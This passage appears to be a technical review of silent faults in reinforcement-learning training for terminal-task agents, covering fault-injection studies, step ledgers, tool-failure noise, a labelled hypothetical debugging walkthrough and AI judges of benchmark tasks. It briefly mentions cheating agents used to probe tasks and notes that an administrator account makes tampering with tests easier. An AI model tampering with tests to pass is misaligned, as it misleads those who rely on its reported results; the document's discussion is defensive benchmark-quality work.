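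Larger doses can lower the return consistently, but a limit set three standard deviations below the healthy mean misses most moderate losses. If a fault lowers the return by one standard deviation, a single run has about a 2% chance of falling below the limit. The chance is 16% for a loss of two standard deviations and 50% for a loss of three. A limit closer to the healthy mean would catch more faults but also flag more healthy runs.

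*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. It split the runs into two groups of five, and the difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant. An engineer who had changed a setting between the groups would probably have credited the setting for the difference.

Mutation testing, which puts bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them, has the same problem. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that comparing the average rewards of healthy and faulty agents missed many bugs. In one case, only 25% of the comparisons exposed the bug. Comparing the whole distribution of rewards across runs worked better but requires many runs of each version.

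Final scores seem to vary less between seeds in some language-model experiments. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics had average scores between 49.5% and 50.2%, though they differed by 2.3 points on one of the six tests. *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds.

The path to that score can vary more between seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with two seeds. One run peaked at step 150 and finished 3.3 points below that peak, while the other peaked at the last step. The number of rollouts in mixed groups fell from 184 to 144 out of 256 in the first run and rose from 112 to 168 in the second. Someone who had only the first run might look for the cause of a late decline that didn't occur in the second.

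Teams often have only one training run. Each main result in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on multi-turn agents, comes from a single seed. Repeating the evaluation takes less compute than repeating the training, but it shows only part of the variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the variation from sampling test questions. Even for a fixed coding agent, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 evaluation runs and a 1-point gain about 36, according to a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

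### A perfect score from a broken reward

One fault that Gou and Lu injected replaced every reward with zero. On Pendulum and Pusher, a perfect policy scores 0 and every mistake subtracts points, so the log showed the best possible return. In a clean environment, the same policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on Pendulum and between −99 and −129 on Pusher.

Both curve checks caught this fault on Pendulum, but only because the return started at 0, so it never rose, and ended far above the returns of the healthy runs. A check that only required a high final return would have missed the fault. A terminal verifier that accepts everything would produce a similar log, with a reward of 1 from the first step.

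### Most of the missed faults did little harm

Gou and Lu tested all 1,060 final policies for 50 episodes each in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs with a boundary fault that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. The other five were all on Pendulum, and the researchers say they can't distinguish those runs from rare bad seeds.

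Another 106 policies also scored more than three standard deviations below normal, and all of them had failed at least one curve check. The checks therefore flagged 106 of the 111 clearly damaged policies, even though they missed most faults. For someone who only wants a working pendulum controller, the curve may be enough.

This defence is weaker when comparing two training methods. If only one method's logged rewards were faulty, the fault would look like a difference between the methods. The definition of damage is also lenient, because a fault that consistently lowered performance by two standard deviations would usually count as harmless.

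Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold for sparse rewards and long tasks, and most terminal training has both. An episode of Pendulum lasts 200 steps and has a reward at each one, so if 1% of rewards are mistakenly set to zero, each episode still has about 198 correct rewards. In a terminal run with one pass-or-fail score per rollout, setting 1% of rewards to zero replaces the entire score of one rollout in a hundred.

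Wrong observations may also do more lasting damage in a terminal than in the pendulum task. The pendulum agent receives a new angle and speed at every step, which limits the effect of one bad reading. A terminal agent that sees a file listing with one entry missing keeps that listing in its history and may act on it many commands later.

### Keeping the books on both sides

One check, a step ledger, caught every fault in the data. A small program around each environment records the observation the environment gave, the action it received and what it returned. Another program records what the trainer sent and received. Comparing the two records step by step finds the first value that differs, which identifies the step, the environment and the type of data.

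On the three tasks where Gou and Lu used it, the ledger flagged all 585 runs with corrupted data and none of the 81 runs without it. It added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum and didn't change any policy's final weights. It also worked when the environment and trainer were on different computers.

Detecting all of these faults is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers define them as differences between the two sides being compared. The useful results are that the comparison works in practice, adds little overhead and needs no healthy run for reference. Comparing final weights also catches nearly all of these faults, but only when a run with the same seed repeats exactly, and large language-model runs often don't. *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, for example, does not guarantee that its distributed software repeats a run bit for bit.

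Similar faults occur in released libraries. In version 1.22 of PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, a wrapper turned some continuous actions into whole numbers, so an environment could receive 0 when the policy had chosen 0.7. In version 0.4.2 of Tianshou, a training library, an agent lost any reward it earned while its opponent was moving. A step ledger should expose both faults if one of its two records is made before the faulty code runs and the other after.

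The fault in Gymnasium's episode statistics affected the log and not the training data, so finding it requires another check. It appeared in same-step mode, where an environment starts a new episode within the step that ended the old one (*The Value of Autoresetting*). Gou and Lu tested it with five-step episodes that had a total reward of 15. After each environment's first episode, the log showed 14 over four steps. Gymnasium's documentation lists the statistics tool as compatible with this mode (Farama Foundation, *Deep Dive*). An independent count of episodes and rewards, kept alongside the environment, exposed the error.

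Neither record can show that the environment itself is correct. If a verifier wrongly returns 0 and the trainer receives 0, the values match, so the error goes undetected. A terminal version of the ledger would probably have caught about half of the faults in earlier sections.

| Fault | Would the two records differ? |
|---|---|
| CoTrace's training software discarded the task description | Yes |
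| Amazon's sandbox service reported failed commands as successful | Yes, if the sandbox recorded the original exit status |
| A parser failed to recognise valid tool calls | Yes, if the trainer's record included the policy's raw text |
| KAT-Coder's verifiers read the wrong environment variables | No |
| One rollout's data leaked into another's simulated mailbox | No |
| Tests accepted a wrong repair | No |

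A terminal ledger would also have to allow for deliberate changes. Harnesses shorten long outputs and summarise old turns, so a simple comparison would flag thousands of legitimate differences. If the ledger recorded the text before and after each such change, teams could tell a deliberate change from a lost message.

### Tools that fail with an error message

Wu and colleagues used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips with six search tools for things like flights, restaurants and accommodation. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. A plan succeeds only if it meets all of the user's requirements and follows a set of common-sense rules, such as including accommodation for every night.

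The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 1,000 such requests, in groups of eight rollouts. The reward gave one point for meeting all the common-sense rules, one for meeting all the user's requirements and a third for doing both. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied that chance from 0% to 10% and tested each resulting model on 1,000 requests with reliable tools.

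| Chance that a tool call fails in training | Effect on training | Success rate with reliable tools | Rollouts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 48.2% | 0% |
| 5% | Little change | Close to the fault-free result | about 38% |
| 10% | Slower and more erratic | Clearly lower | about 62% |

For the runs with injected failures, the paper shows success rates only in a chart. The last column is calculated assuming independent failures and 9.2 tool calls per rollout, the average in the worked examples the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. If 5% of tool calls fail, about 98% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one affected rollout, yet training still worked at that rate. For comparison, KAT-Coder's audit found sandbox failures in about 16% of rollouts.

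The likely reason is that the agent can read the message and try again. The experiment made this harder than necessary, because the prompt told the agent to treat all tool outputs as authoritative, and the message said that the tool was unavailable without suggesting that the problem might be temporary. If the agent believed the message, it would give up on finding a hotel and fail the whole task. With a message such as "temporary error, please retry", 10% noise might have done less damage. Wu and colleagues don't test this, and they report no repeat runs with other seeds, so the exact level at which noise becomes harmful is uncertain.

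Other teams add tool failures on purpose. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained with gradually increasing noise matched or slightly beat one trained without it on standard tests, and did much better when the tools were unreliable. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also raises the difficulty in steps, and the faults it injects include truncated and misleading outputs. Wu and colleagues used a constant failure rate, which may be harder on a policy that hasn't learned the task yet.

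### When does a fault show up?

In both experiments, a fault became visible on the learning curve only when it lowered reward by more than the ordinary variation between runs. The fault rate alone doesn't determine when that happens. On Pendulum, a run with 10% of its values wrong usually passed, while in TravelPlanner, failures in 10% of tool calls clearly hurt performance. The experiments differ in their rewards, task length and whether the policy could detect the fault, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

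Rollout length probably matters a good deal. If the damage depends on the share of rollouts with at least one failure, the tolerated rate of 5% per call is equivalent to about 1.9% per command in a 25-command rollout and 0.16% in a 300-command rollout. The harmful rate of 10% is equivalent to 3.8% and 0.32%, respectively. These figures are rough, because an agent with 300 commands also has more chances to recover.

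A learning curve can also show that something is wrong without showing the cause. With 10% of tool calls failing, the training curve rose slowly and erratically. The KwaiKAT team saw the same pattern and blamed its algorithm. Wu and colleagues knew the cause because they had injected the fault themselves and had a fault-free curve for comparison. Anyone with access to the rollouts could have found it in minutes by counting error messages, but that wouldn't work for a fault that produces none.

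The effects of wrong scores can also take a long time to appear. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with wrong labels showed signs of collapse on a competition-mathematics test only after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer and found that most models tolerated up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science, but got worse on graph problems when 50% of the labels were wrong.

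*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, attributes most such disagreements to differences in the type of error, the setting or the amount of training. In terminal training, verifiers can make both random mistakes and a different type that follows the model's own errors.

### What a terminal experiment would need

Neither injection experiment covers silent faults in long tasks that are scored only at the end. An experiment that did would need realistic faults. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) shows one way to collect them for failures that produce an error message. It logged 177,700 tool results from existing benchmarks, found errors in 24,510 of them and grouped the errors into eight families to inject into training.

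Silent faults leave no such log, so researchers have to invent them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tested agents without training them, changed numbers by 20 to 60% or removed an item from a list. It also recorded whether each fault occurred. Two kinds of fault, which were triggered only when the agent called a particular tool, occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials. Without this record, researchers could mistake a fault that never occurred for one that did no harm.

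The researchers would also need a true score for every rollout, from a copy of the verifier that the injected faults can't affect. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting such a score beside the training reward. The gap between the two would show when the training reward stopped reflecting the policy's performance, and tests on held-out tasks would show when the policy got worse. The runs should continue well past step 300, where the TMAX collapses began.

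Computing time is the main obstacle. Gou and Lu's 315 faulty Pendulum runs, plus ten fault-free ones, would take about an hour and a half in sequence, at about 16 seconds each. One of Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter runs takes 176 GPU hours, so the same number of runs would take about 57,000 GPU hours.

A well-funded team could run a smaller design. Testing six faults at two doses with three seeds each, plus ten fault-free runs, would take 46 runs and about 8,100 GPU hours at that rate, or three times the compute of CANOPY's main run. If scores varied between seeds by 1.6 points, as in the noisiest *DAGent* results, this design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss from any one fault at a given dose. It would miss most 1-point losses, and real terminal runs would probably take more GPU hours.

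## Finding the cause of a failing run: which checks to make, and in what order

A team with a failing run has to search for the fault, and few teams can repeat the run for every possible cause. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, an appendix to an online course, recommends checking the environment and data first, then the evaluation, then the reward, and the algorithm last. If the sandbox or the tests are wrong, the policy still learns from bad data, even with a better learning rate. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of terminal tasks, starts its task review with the least expensive checks, so human reviewers see only the tasks that pass the automated ones. Starting with the least expensive checks usually gives the same order as the guide's, because teams can check tasks and sandboxes without any training.

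A hypothetical example shows how a team could search for the cause of a failing run. The team trains a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 terminal tasks, with eight rollouts on each of 32 tasks per update. Average reward starts at 4% and is still 4% after 100 updates.

### Where the 4% comes from

The team can start with the rewards it already has from 25,600 rollouts in 3,200 groups. If the policy solved every task 4% of the time, about 890 groups (28%) would contain both successes and failures. In the invented run, only 64 do. Every rollout passed in another 96 groups and failed in the remaining 3,040.

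This count takes minutes and narrows down the possible causes. With 890 mixed groups, the model would have had plenty to learn from, so the team would suspect the trainer or random verifier errors, which also produce mixed groups. With only 64, the problem is more likely to be in the tasks, the sandboxes or the harness.

### Two runs that need no model

Next, the team runs every task twice without the language model. The do-nothing run issues no commands before the tests, which should fail. The reference run carries out the known solution, after which the tests should pass. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, requires both runs because they show that the tests can fail and that the task is solvable.

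In the invented run, 60 of the 2,000 tasks pass with no work. They account for the 96 groups that always passed and for three of the four percentage points of average reward, so the policy's real success rate is only about 1%. The reference solution fails on another 120 tasks. Those tasks need fixing, but they can't explain the flat curve, because removing them would raise average reward only from 4.0% to 4.3%. Without this calculation, a team could easily stop at the first fault it finds.

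A do-nothing run can also reveal a harness that doesn't fully reset between episodes, a problem Auriel W describes. If a reused sandbox still contains the previous agent's finished work, the tests will pass even though the current agent did nothing.

A single failure can happen by chance, so the team repeats the 120 failed reference runs, and 114 fail again. If the verifier were rejecting 6% of correct solutions at random, only about seven would have failed again. Most of these tasks are therefore consistently broken.

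Sometimes the solution varies between runs. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent trains a small model of word meanings. In 25 runs, the expected answer to one word puzzle ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th, so a test that required it to rank in the top ten would have passed some runs and failed others. A team can check whether the solution or the verifier is varying by grading the same finished work several times. Terminal-Bench 3.0 makes this easier by saving the agent's files and grading them in a separate container.

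Other task suites apply similar rules. *SkillsBench* (2026) rejects any task whose reference solution fails any test. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) also requires the solution to run reproducibly, and uses a language model to check that the instructions contain enough information to satisfy the verifier. Terminal-Bench 3.0 adds runs by a frontier agent and by an agent that tries to cheat.

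A reference solution that once passed can fail later. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and some agents' scores rose by up to 12 points after repairs. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks depended on software outside the container that had changed since the release. Eight others allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. A team should therefore rerun the reference solutions shortly before a long training run, on the machines that the training will use.

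Even a reliable reference solution doesn't prove that an agent could solve the task. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, is suspicious of solutions that apply a fix without first running a command that would reveal the problem, because the author may have relied on knowledge that isn't in the instruction.

### Did the tests actually run?

A test command can finish without running the intended tests. To catch this, the AutoBuilder system described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* uses two AI agents. The first writes a script that installs a repository's software and runs its tests. The second tries the script in a clean sandbox, reads the test framework's structured report, and accepts the environment only if the framework found more than 90% of the expected tests and the results are the same across runs.

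AutoBuilder doesn't rely on the exit code. Harbor's *Task Structure* includes a sample script that does, giving a reward of 1 if the test command returns 0 and a reward of 0 otherwise. A failed download can then make every reward 0, as in the Verl-SWE-RL case. Failed tests can also look successful if a script passes the test output through a second program to save it, because the shell normally returns the second program's exit code.

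Running the grader on an untouched repository and on the reference repair would catch both of these errors. Counting the tests that ran helps catch a third problem, when only part of the suite runs. If only 3 of 30 tests run, they may be enough to tell the untouched repository from the reference repair, but many wrong repairs would also pass.

If 30 tests are expected, 28 are enough to meet the 90% threshold, but the two missing ones may be the only tests of the bug. A team could prevent this by also requiring every test that should fail before the repair and pass after it. The KwaiKAT team built over 100,000 environments with AutoBuilder but doesn't report how many faulty environments its rule caught that checking the exit code would have missed.

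In the invented run, all the expected tests appear in the reports, so the tests are not the reason for the flat curve.

### Can the trainer learn anything at all?

A probe environment is a task so simple that a working training program should learn it quickly. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of a training library, provides four for language models and recommends this order:

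| Probe | What the model has to do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant target | Write the same digit every time | The text, the reward or the update is not connected properly |
| Conditional target | Read a digit *d* and write (*d* mod 3) + 1 | The prompt doesn't reach the model, or rewards are matched to the wrong prompts |
| Two inputs | Read two digits and apply the same rule to their sum | Part of the prompt is missing |
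| Grid navigation | Move left, stay or move right until it reaches a target | The history, the action parser or the reward over several turns is wrong |

AgileRL advises moving to the next probe only after accuracy is high and stable. The order matters because each probe adds one requirement. A model that doesn't use its prompt can still learn a constant target, but it will fail the probe whose target depends on the prompt. In the grid probe, the target appears only in the opening message and later messages contain only the current position, so an agent that loses its history no longer has the target.

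The rewards in the first three probes have a loophole. The answer is always 1, 2 or 3, and the model gets +1 if the right digit appears anywhere in its text. A model that always writes "123" would get full reward without reading the prompt. Some of AgileRL's scripts avoid this by checking whether the whole answer matches exactly, and a team should use that stricter score to decide whether a probe has passed.

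For PPO, AgileRL has separate probes for the critic. In the simplest one, the agent always sees the same observation and receives a reward of 1, so the critic should learn to predict 1. For a similar check on real data, WalkingLabs suggests freezing the policy, training only the critic on a fixed batch of rollouts, and seeing whether it learns to predict their returns.

These probes use very little computing time. An update on 256 one-digit answers needs a few hundred generated tokens, compared with about 2.6 million for 256 terminal rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. But the probes involve no shell or tests, and they are too short to reveal errors that build up over a long rollout.

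In the invented run, the model learns all four, so the basic training loop works and the fault is probably somewhere between the prompt and the verifier.

### What to record for each rollout

The reference runs skipped the prompt and the parser, because Harbor executes the solution script directly. To check those parts, the team needs a record of how each of the policy's own rollouts ended.

| What to count | Invented run | What an unusual value would suggest |
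|---|---|---|
| Submitted its work | 91% of rollouts | If low, missing instructions or a submission command that doesn't work |
| Reached the token limit | 4% | If high, a small budget or an agent that doesn't know how to finish |
| Ran out of time | 3% | If high, slow sandboxes or commands that wait for input |
| Infrastructure fault | 2% | If high, failing sandboxes, whose rollouts belong in quarantine |
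| Parser repaired a command | 1% | If rising, a command format that is breaking down |
| Group had zero variance | 98% of groups | If high, tasks that always pass or always fail |

The harness has to record these events explicitly. Auriel W has seen harnesses that return a default value when a call takes too long, so a timeout looks like a normal answer. WalkingLabs also recommends recording which version of the policy generated each rollout, since rollouts from older versions can make the other measurements hard to interpret.

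Breaking the counts down by task helps reveal faults in individual tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a set of 82 difficult tasks selected from 6,627 candidates. During the selection, reviewers found a task on which every attempt timed out because a helper program never sent the events the agent was supposed to respond to. A fault like this would hardly change the timeout rate averaged over thousands of tasks, but it would be obvious in a table of timeouts by task.

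The only alarming figure in the invented run is the share of zero-variance groups. The agent usually submits its work and the tests run, but the work fails them, and the counts don't show why.

### Reading twenty rollouts

WalkingLabs recommends reading high-reward rollouts, low-reward rollouts and a random sample from the latest checkpoint. Separate samples matter when successes are rare, because a small random sample may contain none.

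The team reads ten rewarded rollouts and ten failed ones. Seven of the rewarded rollouts come from the tasks that pass even when the agent does no work. In nine of the failed rollouts, the agent produces a plausible result but gets a "Permission denied" message when it tries to save it in the task's directory. It then saves the file in its home directory and submits. The tests fail because the file isn't in the task's directory.

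Only 40 tasks ask for the result in a place where the agent can write, and these produced the 64 mixed groups. The reference runs did not reveal the permission problem because the team's script ran them from the administrator account, while the agent had an ordinary account.

If the ten failures had been unrelated, the tasks might simply have been too hard. Bercovich recommends running an agent five times on a task and looking for a shared cause. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening files in nano, an interactive editor it couldn't operate, and got stuck. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for choosing benchmark tasks, under which a task is kept only if agents fail because they lack the ability, and not because the instructions are unclear or the environment is broken.

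### Confirming the cause

An error message that appears in most failures may not be their cause. Bercovich suggests turning an agent's log into a script and stepping through it inside the container, which the team can do with a failed rollout. If the script fails when run from the agent's account but passes from the administrator's, permissions caused that failure.

The team then corrects the permissions and tests the original, untrained weights on 200 sound tasks, with four rollouts each. Of the 800 rollouts, 120 succeed, up from 9 before the correction. The weights and tasks are the same both times, so the correction explains the difference.

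Either giving the agent an administrator account or opening only the task's directory to it would have corrected the fault. Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted access, because working around permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. But an administrator account also makes it easier to tamper with the tests, so opening only the directory would have been safer here.

Training can now resume. If reward still doesn't rise even though many groups contain both successes and failures, the algorithm is the most likely cause. The team then has good reason to check the learning rate and look for training-inference mismatch, or to use compute on an overfitting test.

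### When reward suddenly moves

A sudden drop in reward is more urgent to investigate than a flat curve. The team has to find out whether the policy got worse or something around it changed. Suppose reward in the invented run climbs to 22% by update 150 and falls to 14% by update 180. When the team tested the policy at update 150, it solved 20% of their 200 fixed tasks.

The team can rerun those tasks with the saved weights from update 150. If the score is still about 20%, the surrounding software probably hasn't changed and the later updates harmed the policy. If the score is now 13%, the cause is outside the weights. With 800 rollouts in each test, a difference of less than about four points could be chance.

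The rerun should use as many sandboxes at once as training does. With fewer, a fault that appears only under load would not show up, and the team would wrongly blame the policy.

If the old weights score lower, regrading their saved files from update 150 can narrow the search further. A different score for the same files points to the verifier, and an unchanged score points to the sandbox, the harness or the inference engine. The tasks also have to stay the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses version numbers to show whether a change to a task requires rerunning old attempts, requires only regrading them, or leaves them valid.

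### What the checks cost

Testing to diagnose one run should cost much less than the evaluations behind Harbor-Index, for which Terminal-Bench spent more than $300,000 on computing. That project had to choose the best tasks from thousands of candidates, which is a much larger job.

The targets in Abundant AI's guide are under two minutes to install a task's software, under six for the agent and under three for the tests. The table uses those targets to estimate how long the checks take in the invented run.

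| Item | Sandbox time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting mixed groups | None | Minutes of an engineer's time |
| Do-nothing and reference runs on 2,000 tasks | 530 hours | No graphics processors |
| Repeating 120 failed reference runs | 22 hours | No graphics processors |
| Reading 20 rollouts | None | 3 hours 20 minutes of an engineer's time |
| 200 tasks before and after the correction | 290 hours | Generating 1,600 rollouts |
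| The 100 failed updates, for comparison | 4,700 hours | Generating 25,600 rollouts, plus training |

The reading time assumes ten minutes per rollout, which is what Terminal-Bench's reviewers needed. Sampling can make the most time-consuming check much shorter. Do-nothing and reference runs on a random sample of 200 tasks would take about 53 hours and expose any fault that affects a large share of the tasks, although they wouldn't identify every broken task.

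The team in the invented run could also have saved time by reading rollouts on the first day, since three hours of reading gave them the decisive clue. Reading early makes sense when rollouts are short and the engineers know the tasks well. But it can't reliably show how many tasks are broken or whether a verifier gives the same result twice, so the automated runs are still needed.

### Can a tool find the cause?

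Automated diagnosis of reinforcement learning faults predates training on terminal tasks. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) presented a tool that monitors rewards, actions and weights during training and prints a warning when they break certain rules. It correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults in programs from Stack Overflow and slowed training by an average of 16%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 52% to 98%.

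The researchers also asked 15 people to find five planted faults. Participants found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, then another 3.13 in 10 minutes with it. The comparison is biased towards the tool because participants already knew the program when they started using it. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which is help that a team with a real failure doesn't have.

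Most of the test programs balanced a pole on a cart, and rules designed for such tasks may not suit a terminal. One rule flags an agent that repeats an action more than ten times. In a task that Bercovich wrote, the agent installs Windows XP in a virtual machine and must check the disk every few minutes for 30 to 60 minutes, so repetition is correct.

RLExplorer can also detect a symptom without finding its cause. In one program, it warned that the final rewards were far too low but missed an incorrect reward calculation. In the invented run, a tool like this would probably have reported the low reward but not the file permissions.

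Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a stricter test for diagnostic aids. An AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent, along with a method that is supposed to explain the agent's behaviour. It can use the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain. The score depends on how well the repaired agent performs:

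$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here *P* is the agent's performance after the repair, with the fault, and without the fault. The clip keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the agent earns 20 points with the fault, 100 without it and 80 after the repair, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 0.60 without any explanation method, the method adds only the remaining 0.15.

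The planned settings are a small treasure hunt, a data-centre cooling system and a network of traffic lights. One fault makes a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. Another multiplies a reward's value by 0.3 instead of 0.99 for each step of delay. A treasure worth 10 points after five steps then counts as 0.02 points instead of 9.5, so the agent collects smaller treasures nearby instead.

Each combination of fault and explanation method gets at least six runs. In comparison runs, the coding agent gets either no explanation method or a plain description of the fault. If it fails even with the description, the difficulty is in repairing the fault, not diagnosing it.

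The paper contains a design and hypotheses but no results, so it doesn't yet show that any method helps. Rachum and colleagues expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. For example, the 120 failed reference solutions in the invented run could mislead a team this way. Rachum and colleagues also cite Haque and colleagues (2025), who found that adding complete execution traces helped in only two of six combinations of dataset and model.

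The same design could test diagnostic aids for terminal training, for example by planting a permissions fault. But planted faults may differ from the ones teams encounter, and a language model may identify a standard bug from its training data even without the explanation.

### What automated readers miss

AI judges save many hours of reading, but Harbor-Index shows that they also miss faulty tasks. An AI auditor reduced 1,311 difficult tasks to 307, and human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In a check on 74 tasks, two AI auditors agreed on 89% of their decisions, but both could have made the same mistakes.

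After several rounds of repairs, a judge model reviewed 1,414 attempts on the final tasks and disagreed with the verifier on only 48 (3.4%). Of those 48, 39 were failures that the judge blamed on the verifier or the infrastructure. The judge confirmed only 134 successes, so if all 39 should have passed, the system had rejected 23% of the successful attempts (39 of 173). When most attempts fail, overall agreement can be high even if the system rejects a large share of the successful ones.

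Fixed lists of failure types worked badly too. Six reviewers spent about 66 hours labelling 200 attempts using 18 types. They often disagreed, partly because one attempt could contain several failures. After 14 rounds of prompt changes, the model judge could apply only six of the types reliably.

Terminal-Bench then moved its judges into the task's container, where they can rerun the verifier on the agent's submission, and let them describe the problem in their own words. Human reviewers confirmed and fixed many of the task faults that these judges reported.

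The team has also proposed a test of the judge's explanation, but has not run it yet because of the cost. The judge would write a hint addressing the suspected problem, and the agent would retry the task with it. A success would support the diagnosis, although one success could be luck, and a good hint can make any task easier. Several attempts with and without the hint would give stronger evidence.
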